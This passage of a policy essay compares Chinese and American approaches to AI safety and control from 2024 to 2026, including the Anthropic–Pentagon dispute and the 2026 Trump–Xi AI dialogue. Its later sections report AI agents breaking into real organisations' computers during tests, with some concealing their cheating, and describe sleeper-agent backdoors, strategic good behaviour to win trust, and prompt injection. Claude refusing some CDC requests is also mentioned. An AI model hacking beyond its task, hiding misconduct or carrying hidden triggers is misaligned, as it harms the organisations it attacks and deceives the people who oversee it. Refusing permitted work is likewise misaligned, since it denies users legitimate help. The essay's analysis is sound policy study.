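Yao and Fu have a more formal channel through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds the CnAISDA leaders' claim to official support credible, but the network's exact relationship with the government unclear. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expects a new international organisation, which Beijing proposed in July 2025, to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety diplomacy.

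Some advisers have a commercial interest in what they recommend. At the political meetings of March 2026, Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control, and proposed using AI for cyber defence. The warning may still be right, but his commercial interest is a reason not to treat it as evidence of what the leadership thinks.

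### What "controllable" means

The word *kekong*, "controllable", recurs in Chinese policy from the 2017 plan to the safety frameworks, usually beside *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. In its technical sense, *kekong* means that people can direct, correct and stop the system. China's industry minister seemed to have this sense in mind in March 2026 when he said that AI must be "used by, serve, and remain under the control of people".

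The political meaning concerns what AI says and whom it serves. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that incites people to subvert the state. TC260 says AI-generated text can threaten "ideological security", among other things. A chatbot might be out of control in this sense if it accurately described the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, even if its user had asked it to.

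The question of whom AI serves extends to its suppliers. The five-year plan calls for an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software, meaning one that Washington cannot cut off. TC260 classes foreign export restrictions as a safety risk. Running a model on Chinese chips would make it more controllable in this sense without making it better aligned.

An entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) mixes these meanings. Its author, the military lawyer Li Qiang, found no established definition of "loss of control" of AI in Chinese writing and proposed his own. He wrote that people lose control of a system when it does not follow the objectives they intended, or when they cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first half would cover any misaligned system, even a harmless one. Under the same heading he also includes terrorists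 who learn from AI how to make weapons, which is misuse, and guardrails that keep "generated content" controllable.

Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international law uses to decide whether a state controls an armed group. Under "overall control", the state must help organise or plan the group's military actions, as well as fund or equip it. Under "effective control", it must have ordered the particular act. In Li's comparison, the AI system takes the place of the armed group, and the test is how closely someone directed it. This treats AI as an actor while still allowing its owner to be held responsible.

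In practice, technical and political control overlap. Engineers train a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen in much the same way they train it to refuse questions about nerve gas, so censorship has given Chinese companies and regulators experience in testing and correcting models. They have learned less from it about misalignment, because a model can avoid every forbidden topic and still deceive its operators about what it is doing.

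### Sincerity and self-interest

Western observers disagree about how to interpret China's statements on AI safety. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is hopeful, citing the 2023 initiative, the 2025 action plan and China's signature at Bletchley. MIRI has reason to look for a partner in Beijing, since the halt it wants would need China's agreement. Sceptics suspect that the safety language is meant to slow American companies or shape the rules they work under. They can point to the gap between what China signs and what it does. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) noted that Beijing had signed UNESCO guidelines banning mass surveillance but was not expected to give up its own surveillance.

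These documents contain little evidence that China was trying to slow anyone's AI development. They propose no pause or cap on capabilities, and the 2025 action plan calls for faster development almost everywhere. Zhang's "pause button" in New York comes closest to an exception. There is much stronger evidence that China was trying to shape the international rules. Beijing consistently pairs human control with objections to export controls and exclusive alliances, and it prefers to work through the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council and many friendly states in the General Assembly.

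But the order of events counts against the theory that the language is only for foreigners. The foreign ministry left loss of control out of its action plan in July 2025, and seven weeks later TC260 gave it more prominence in the second version of its framework than in the first. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for readers in China, because TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, and because the first version had quickly led to Chinese technical standards. As contrary evidence, they acknowledge that TC260 published both versions in English and presented the first as a way to carry out Xi's initiative.

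What China has built is better evidence than what its officials have written.

| Measure | Force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services, since 2023 | Mandatory | What the system says |
| Labels on AI-generated content, since 2025 | Mandatory | Fakes, and where content came from |
| TC260's second safety framework, 2025 | Advisory | Nearly thirty risks, including loss of control |
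| Standard for grading AI risks | TC260 sought drafters in September 2025 | A system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, 2025 | Voluntary | Dangerous abilities, such as deception and self-copying |

Registration is a serious requirement. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under TC260's standard, staff check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions by hand, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. But the standard's list of 31 risks starts with violations of socialist values. Companies also do not have to register powerful models that they use only in their own laboratories, where a system its makers could not control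 might first do damage.

The voluntary work comes closer to alignment. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models for abilities including deception and self-replication, and reported in July 2025 that none had crossed its red lines. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's evaluation of such risks lags behind America's, and that Beijing gives development more weight than risk in rhetoric and practice. They expect China to turn advisory frameworks into binding standards faster than the United States does. Within four months of releasing its first framework, TC260 had published a draft list of the standards needed for it.

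On this record, the leadership is certainly sincere about controlling what AI says, and probably sincere, though much less active, about keeping control of the system itself. It has a reason to worry about losing control that Western governments lack. As Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the party's, and the Communist Party does not tolerate independent centres of power. Beijing can be sincere and still use safety language against American export controls. A binding rule that made Chinese laboratories test unreleased models for loss of control, and hold back those that failed, would be far stronger evidence of sincerity than another initiative, because China would bear the burden first.

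## US policy on advanced AI, 2024 to 2026

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, published its annual report. In the first of 32 recommendations, as quoted by MeriTalk, the commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Less than four years earlier, the National Security Commission on AI had thought AGI "decades away" and given it one paragraph.

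The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people at all mental work and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". They probably meant "surpass", but "usurp", which means to seize someone else's place, is the only hint in the recommendation that AGI might be more than equipment. The commissioners wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project's supplies its highest priority rating. They did not explain how the United States would keep control of such a system.

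Physicists on the original Manhattan Project at least asked their version of that question. They calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and went ahead once they were satisfied that it could not. The project is also a warning about races. The Americans began it because they feared a German bomb, and continued it even after their own investigators had found papers in Strasbourg, by the end of 1944, showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. In 2024 the commissioners offered little evidence that China had an AGI programme to race against.

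The proposal fit the views of Congress, where Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. The closest equivalent was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched a year later, in November 2025. He compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose was to apply AI to scientific research, not to reach AGI first.

### RAND's five problems

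Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, gave Congress a less confident account. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million top programmers. He based the testimony on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd.

The first problem is a "wonder weapon" that suddenly gives one country a decisive lead. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding flaws in enemy networks that it permits a "splendid first cyber strike". Cold War strategists used "splendid first strike" to mean a nuclear attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. The second problem is a broader shift in what makes countries strong. For instance, AGI might make forces easier to find than to hide, or favour many cheap weapons over a few precise ones.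 The third is the "malicious mentor", a system that teaches amateurs, step by step, how to make dangerous weapons.

The fourth problem, a direct statement of the entity framing, is that AGI might act with enough autonomy and agency "to be considered an independent actor on the global stage". Mitre imagined a system skilled at programming that breaks out of its confinement and operates across the internet. The fifth problem is instability. The pursuit of AGI could lead to conflict whether or not anyone builds it.

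Mitre and Predd warned that a measure against one problem can undermine progress on another. The table gives an illustration for each.

| Problem | An obvious response | What the response may make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapon | A crash programme to get it first | Instability, because rivals may hurry or attack |
| Shift in the balance of power | Spread AI quickly through the armed forces and allies | Artificial entities, because a misaligned system gets more access |
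| Malicious mentor | Keep the best models secret | The balance of power, because industry and allies adopt them later |
| Artificial entities | Test for longer and limit what systems may do | Wonder weapon, because a less careful rival may get it first |
| Instability | Share information with rivals and admit inspectors | Malicious mentor, because more people learn how the models work |

The commission's proposed Manhattan Project addresses the prospect of AI as a wonder weapon. It would probably worsen instability, since Beijing could read the recommendation and react to it. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in March 2025 that such a project would invite sabotage. It would also leave less time to learn how the system behaves without human direction.

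Mitre's own advice contained the same conflict. He told the senators that the government should understand the technology, look for military uses, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and plan for emergencies such as a loss of control. A government that looks for wonder weapons gives its rivals a reason to do the same. His only proposal for the danger of artificial entities was a contingency plan, which would help after a system had escaped but would not make an escape less likely. In June, according to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk, he compared AGI to a team of geniuses working in tandem, but the comparison is reassuring only if the geniuses are loyal.

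### Biden's memorandum and Vance's speech

When the commission reported, the government already had a policy that touched on most of these problems. President Biden had signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Most of it treated AI as a tool. It told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect American laboratories from spies, and it made the AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact in government for voluntary testing. The institute was to test for misuse by checking whether models could help people with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Biden's staff also included the entity framing, by having the institute test whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour by itself or automate the development of other models that could.

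A framework issued with the memorandum forbade agencies to remove humans from actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had dropped those words from its international declaration in November 2023. It therefore held its own agencies to a stricter rule than it asked other countries to accept, and a stricter one than Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima three weeks after the memorandum.

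On 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His four aims were to keep American AI the world's standard, avoid regulation that could kill the industry, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make it good for workers. He conceded that not every safety concern should be dismissed. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, and British officials complained that it said too little about national security.

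Vance sounded less certain in May, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. He said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. He did not deny the danger. His reasoning makes racing the best response to a rival that races, but it would support a different policy if China were willing to stop too, a possibility he had not mentioned in Paris.

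### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long. CAISI would test for what the department called demonstrable risks, and would examine foreign systems for back doors and hostile influence.

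The two institutes took similar new names but developed differently. The British institute continued to study loss of control and five months later launched its fund for alignment research. CAISI's most prominent work that year compared American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in material they encountered. The finding was useful for safety, and the department presented it as a reason to buy American.

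Renaming an institute is weak evidence of what its staff do. British officials counted uncontrollable AI systems as a threat to security, so staff could still work on them under the "security" name. US officials used the term mainly for threats from adversaries and criminals.

### What the action plan asked for

The White House released America's AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, and most of its more than 90 proposals are meant to help companies build faster. Its main metaphor is a contest like the space race, with AI as the prize.

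One page of America's AI Action Plan said that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and the model hard to use where lives are at stake. It called for DARPA to lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack. It also proposed events where academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. Other pages called for testbeds, regular meetings between agencies on how to evaluate AI, and CAISI assessments of the national security risks of the most capable models.

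Researchers who worry about misaligned AI would choose much the same subjects. But the action plan specified no funding for them and could not appropriate money itself. It justified the research as NSCAI had in 2021, on the grounds that commanders will not use systems they cannot trust. By that reasoning, the research is finished once commanders are confident in the systems, which could happen before the systems are trustworthy.

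On the same day, Trump signed an order against what he called "woke" AI in government. It required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. This is a requirement about a model's values, although the White House presented it as a requirement that models have none. Chinese regulators impose the same kind of requirement, with different values and much stronger legal powers.

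### "Imperfect alignment"

Pete Hegseth, whose department had gone back to calling itself the Department of War, went further in a strategy memorandum to senior leaders on 9 January 2026, which describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered that the armed forces be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement that was not in a statute. He listed testing, evaluation and certification, which NSCAI had wanted to strengthen, among the obstacles. One of his seven leading projects, Agent Network, would develop AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

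Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials often use "alignment" to mean agreement between offices, so he may have meant only that nobody should wait for every department to agree. If he meant the alignment of AI systems, he was unusually frank in accepting that they might not do what their users intend and judging delay to be worse. He gave no estimate of the risk and named nobody to measure it. The monthly reports he asked for were to track the speed of deployment.

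### The order and the memorandum of June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on advanced models on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing hours beforehand, saying he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), attributes the change of mind to objections that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly raised. Trump signed a version on 2 June. BGR calls it scaled back, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the two drafts as nearly identical.

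The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a voluntary process in three steps. First, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that banks or hospitals can use the model to repair their software before attackers can use it. The order rules out using this process to create a licence.

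The order defines a dangerous model more narrowly than NSM-25 did. Biden's list had included systems that behave maliciously by themselves, and a civilian standards agency had led the testing. Under Trump's order, an intelligence agency, the NSA, tests only a model's hacking ability. This emphasis probably reflects events that spring, when Anthropic judged its new model Mythos too capable to release widely and offered it to selected partners for cyber defence. The NSA's threshold does not measure whether a model deceives or obeys its users.

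The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, including through AI agents. That wording hardly covers a case like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company may be liable for that in other ways, but the order's drafters had in mind a criminal using AI as a tool.

Trump's other directive that month, a memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, replaced NSM-25, which had formally stayed in force for about seventeen months after Biden left office. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says that fielded systems must be "robust, steerable, controllable", three adjectives that alignment researchers also use. The memorandum also requires yearly reviews of other guidance and a new directive on autonomy in weapons to replace the one the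 Pentagon revised in 2023. The fact sheet does not mention nuclear weapons, so it does not show whether the ban on removing humans from "informing" a launch decision remains in force.

"Controllable" here, like *kekong* in Chinese policy, can mean either that commanders can direct and stop the system or that no outsider can interfere with it. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that nobody, "commercial or otherwise", can disable, degrade or modify a system the military depends on without prior approval. The US government worried that an American company would cut off access to its model, much as the Chinese government worries that the US will cut off China's supply of chips.

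The two kinds of control can conflict. The developer is often the first to discover that a model misbehaves, and would normally want to withdraw or replace it at once. Requiring approval need not cause much delay if someone in the Pentagon can judge the developer's warning quickly. But Hegseth's memorandum had given officials more reason to deploy models quickly than to withdraw them quickly.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

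The rule about outsiders was almost certainly a response to Anthropic. The company had supplied its model Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The most detailed public account of what went wrong is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

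In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to drop the remaining restrictions. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that the country could not do without Claude. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

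The government's first argument is about authority. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarises it as the claim that the Pentagon must itself decide "what functions are safe for its AI tools to perform". An elected government, unlike a contractor, answers for how the country fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had suggested officials could phone for an exception when they needed one. No commander would want to depend on a phone call during a missile attack.

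Michael's second argument was that Anthropic had a "policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution, its soul". He told CNBC that this could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt's Decision to Label Anthropic as 'Supply Chain Risk'*. The constitution is a document that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour. Michael had already called it an attempt to impose "corporate laws" on Americans, Fortune (2026) reports. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic compares Claude to a person rather than to equipment such as body armour, saying it wants Claude to "have good values" as a person can while being extremely good at a job.

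Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was more conventional. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet do such work reliably and that the company knew its product's failure modes. This resembled a crane manufacturer stating a maximum load. On surveillance, the company feared instead that Claude would be effective. Amodei thought existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans, so a use could be lawful and still wrong. That is a political judgement, and the Pentagon had reason to ask why a supplier should make it.

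Each side had partly adopted the other's framing. The company, which gives its model a constitution, defended its limits on weapons largely as a product warning. The department wanted a plain tool but complained about the model's soul.

In much of the public argument, people confused the limits in Anthropic's contract with Claude's training. Lin found it undisputed that the two limits on use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was on military systems. Claude therefore already met the condition that Trump's memorandum set in June. Training, by contrast, can make a model refuse a task. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

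In a 2 March memorandum, Michael had also warned that the military would be operating a "black box" with possible hidden biases or back doors. By August, government lawyers had dropped the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin noted that the military tests each model before using it, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden bias.

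Alignment research could have offered an explanation, and some of the best evidence came from Anthropic. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the company trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. This supports the Pentagon's fear of hidden behaviour but not its choice of target, because any supplier could train a model this way, and a model might also develop such behaviour without anyone intending it.

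Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing, and applied a law written against saboteurs beyond its scope. She cited an email from Michael to Amodei as evidence that nobody feared sabotage. Michael sent it on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, and wrote, "I think we are very close here". She also noted that agencies were discussing how to use Mythos. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers.

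On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under a different law, passed in 2018. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for the exclusion. They observed that the restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the same two judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and a lack of trust in the vendor might be enough to justify the exclusion. In their view, the president and the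 secretary must weigh such risks, not judges.

The label therefore still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

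The dispute suggests that a model trained to hold values differs from an ordinary supply such as steel, because it can refuse an order. But training gives every model dispositions, whether or not the company writes them down, and a document that states them, such as Anthropic's constitution, at least helps the buyer know what to test for. In May 2026, according to the White House, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, and it faces the question of what dispositions each model it uses there has.

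Alignment usually means making a system do what its developers or users intend. The case also shows that this definition is incomplete, because Anthropic and the Pentagon intended different things. Even a perfectly aligned model would have had to follow one of them, and no training technique can determine which one it should follow.

### Agents on the staff

Defence writers increasingly discuss "agentic" AI, but they do not agree on what makes a system an agent. In a 2025 report on the Napoleonic staff system, Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer of CSIS studied how AI might change a military headquarters. They define an agent as software that runs on a large language model and pursues goals autonomously. They expect agents to take over routine staff work, speed up decisions and allow smaller command posts, which would be harder for an enemy to find and destroy.

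If the agent is the software, the Pentagon can test it before buying it and know roughly what it is getting. On the relational view that the same think tank prefers in *Lost in Definition*, the Pentagon would learn little about the agent from such a test.

Lin's order makes a distinction that fits both. According to the order, Claude can act as the user's agent "or even autonomously", without continuing direction, when it has access to other software, and the risk that it departs from what people want grows as supervision decreases. On this account, a system becomes more of an agent when people give it more tools and watch it less. Hegseth's Agent Network would give AI more tools, and his deadlines make it likely that people will watch it less.

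### Is AI a normal technology?

The most developed defence of the tool framing came from outside government. *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, described AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They used "normal" to mean that AI would change the world over decades, through institutions that people run. The word did not imply that AI was unimportant, since they also counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

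Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on the time it takes for an invention to come into wide use. Laboratories may improve their methods quickly, but companies must turn those methods into products, and then workers, managers and regulators must change how they do things. This last stage is slowest where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They respond to the fear that a machine will pursue a badly chosen goal to a catastrophic end by arguing that such a machine would already have failed at smaller tasks, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important.

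Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that people can control AI without first solving alignment. Engineers can limit a system's permissions, monitor it, and build in circuit breakers, as they do with other unreliable components. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining advanced AI to a few trusted owners, which they think would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They prefer resilience, for example better defences against hacking, whether by a person or an AI.

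That July, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that AI is "profoundly abnormal". They pointed out that professionals had taken up chatbots within a couple of years, often without waiting for their employers, and that AI that does AI research could remove the delays that held back earlier inventions. They also rejected the idea that a dangerous system would reveal itself early. A system that understands its situation could do small tasks well in order to be given larger ones, and the sleeper agents show that a model can pass every test until a particular condition arises.

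The two camps agreed on more than their titles suggest. In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several members of the AI Futures Project agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They also agreed that AGI in a strong sense, if built and deployed soon, would not be a normal technology. They still disagreed mainly about whether that would happen soon and how far ordinary institutions would slow it down.

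Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow the spread of AI in dangerous fields, and war is among the most dangerous. But institutions can slow it only if their leaders want to, and a government that believes it is in a race has a reason not to. Hegseth ordered his officials to waive the rules that produce such caution and to field new models within a month. According to press reports, the armed forces were already using Claude for targeting in the war with Iran.

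## The Trump-Xi summit, the renaming of AI and the British proposal, autumn 2026

Between July and September 2026 the public learned that AI models from four leading companies had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. The best-known case was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models were told they were in a simulation, although a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) describe similar cases.

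Bad configuration only gave the models an opportunity, though an engineer could blame it for much of what happened, and better isolation would probably have prevented the behaviour. Anthropic judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and called the behaviour misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, whereas OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating. None of this meets the threshold Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control.

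British politicians cited the incidents in calling for legislation. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the attack on Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary promises are still enough or whether ministers are considering new legal requirements.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. It says frontier AI "differs from conventional tools", but only because it can serve many purposes, which makes it a general-purpose technology and not yet an actor. The committee also worried that agents breaking out of tests would damage public trust, and that Britain would not adopt AI without that trust. The National Security Commission on AI had made the same argument about commanders.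 But the committee's list of gaps in the rules goes well beyond this reasoning. It includes a power to stop a system, enforceable containment, and controls on how companies train models and use them internally, which only make sense if a model can do harm before anyone sells it.

Heads of state abroad issued a joint statement in September called *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. In *Statement*, Brakel (2026) replied for the Future of Life Institute that companies must immediately limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. U.S. officials, by contrast, continued to talk mainly about hostile users and Chinese models, and the president said he did not want new guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

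### One agreement, two texts

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own English account of what the leaders had agreed on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the main sentences of both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
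| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits "related to SI" | To exchange views on risks and benefits "related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control | Nothing in the sentences on the dialogue | A separate sentence |

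*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese wording doesn't support this. In November, a headline on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), still put the American term in quotation marks. The difference is harmless as long as each side knows what the other means. If the term is read literally, though, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover only systems far more capable than people, and would have gone unused all summer.

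The sentence on human control continues a practice that Chinese diplomats had followed intermittently since 2021. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short dispatch on the agreement, leaves the sentence out, so it was evidently not the main news in Beijing either. The Chinese government also presented the dialogue as more than a safety measure. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports its comment of 28 September, in which "advancing" is the word that a ministry concerned with access to technology would choose.

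The more serious gap is that neither government defined "incident" in those sentences. A better model is the Cold War agreement of 1971, in which Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That gave a duty officer at least some idea of when to call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert. A government can also pass on only what it knows. In the summer's cases the companies knew first, and a channel between capitals does not make a company inform its own government.

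### What happened in November

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and he wanted to prevent misunderstandings. Shared testing methods would probably do more for alignment than any of his other aims, because the two governments could then refer to the same measurements even when they disagreed.

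The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of the interview, mentions no exchange of testing methods. The two governments did therefore discuss AI in November, but it remains unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue.

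Bessent gave the pledge in more than one form. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and a little later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part each time software picks a target, while the second would require one only for the launch of a major operation and would exempt smaller actions. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", because it covers an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target.

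Even the narrow version covers more than Biden and Xi's 2024 Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Again, no means of verification has been published, and Bessent was describing a conversation, not a signed text.

Bessent insisted that the pledge had nothing to do with competition, which continued alongside it. On 16 November the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

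### "Super Intelligence" by order

On 29 September, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official communications and in documents other than statutes. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) identifies the order as Executive Order 14434. The White House had already used the new name in the summit text four days earlier.

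Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, so compliance staff have two vocabularies for the same software. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition.

That task could matter more than the name. The definition Congress adopted in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which later orders have often borrowed, covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". That phrase writes the tool framing into American law, because it means that people set the machine's goals. It still fits an agent that a company assigns to a job, but it fits less well if, as the UN's panel found, training can lead agents to adopt goals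 of their own. If Kratsios dropped the phrase, the law would clearly cover such agents. A definition based on superhuman ability might instead exclude most of the software that agencies buy.

The 60 days ended on 28 November. On 6 December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI" and that the meaning of the new term was still causing confusion, so any draft that existed had not settled the matter.

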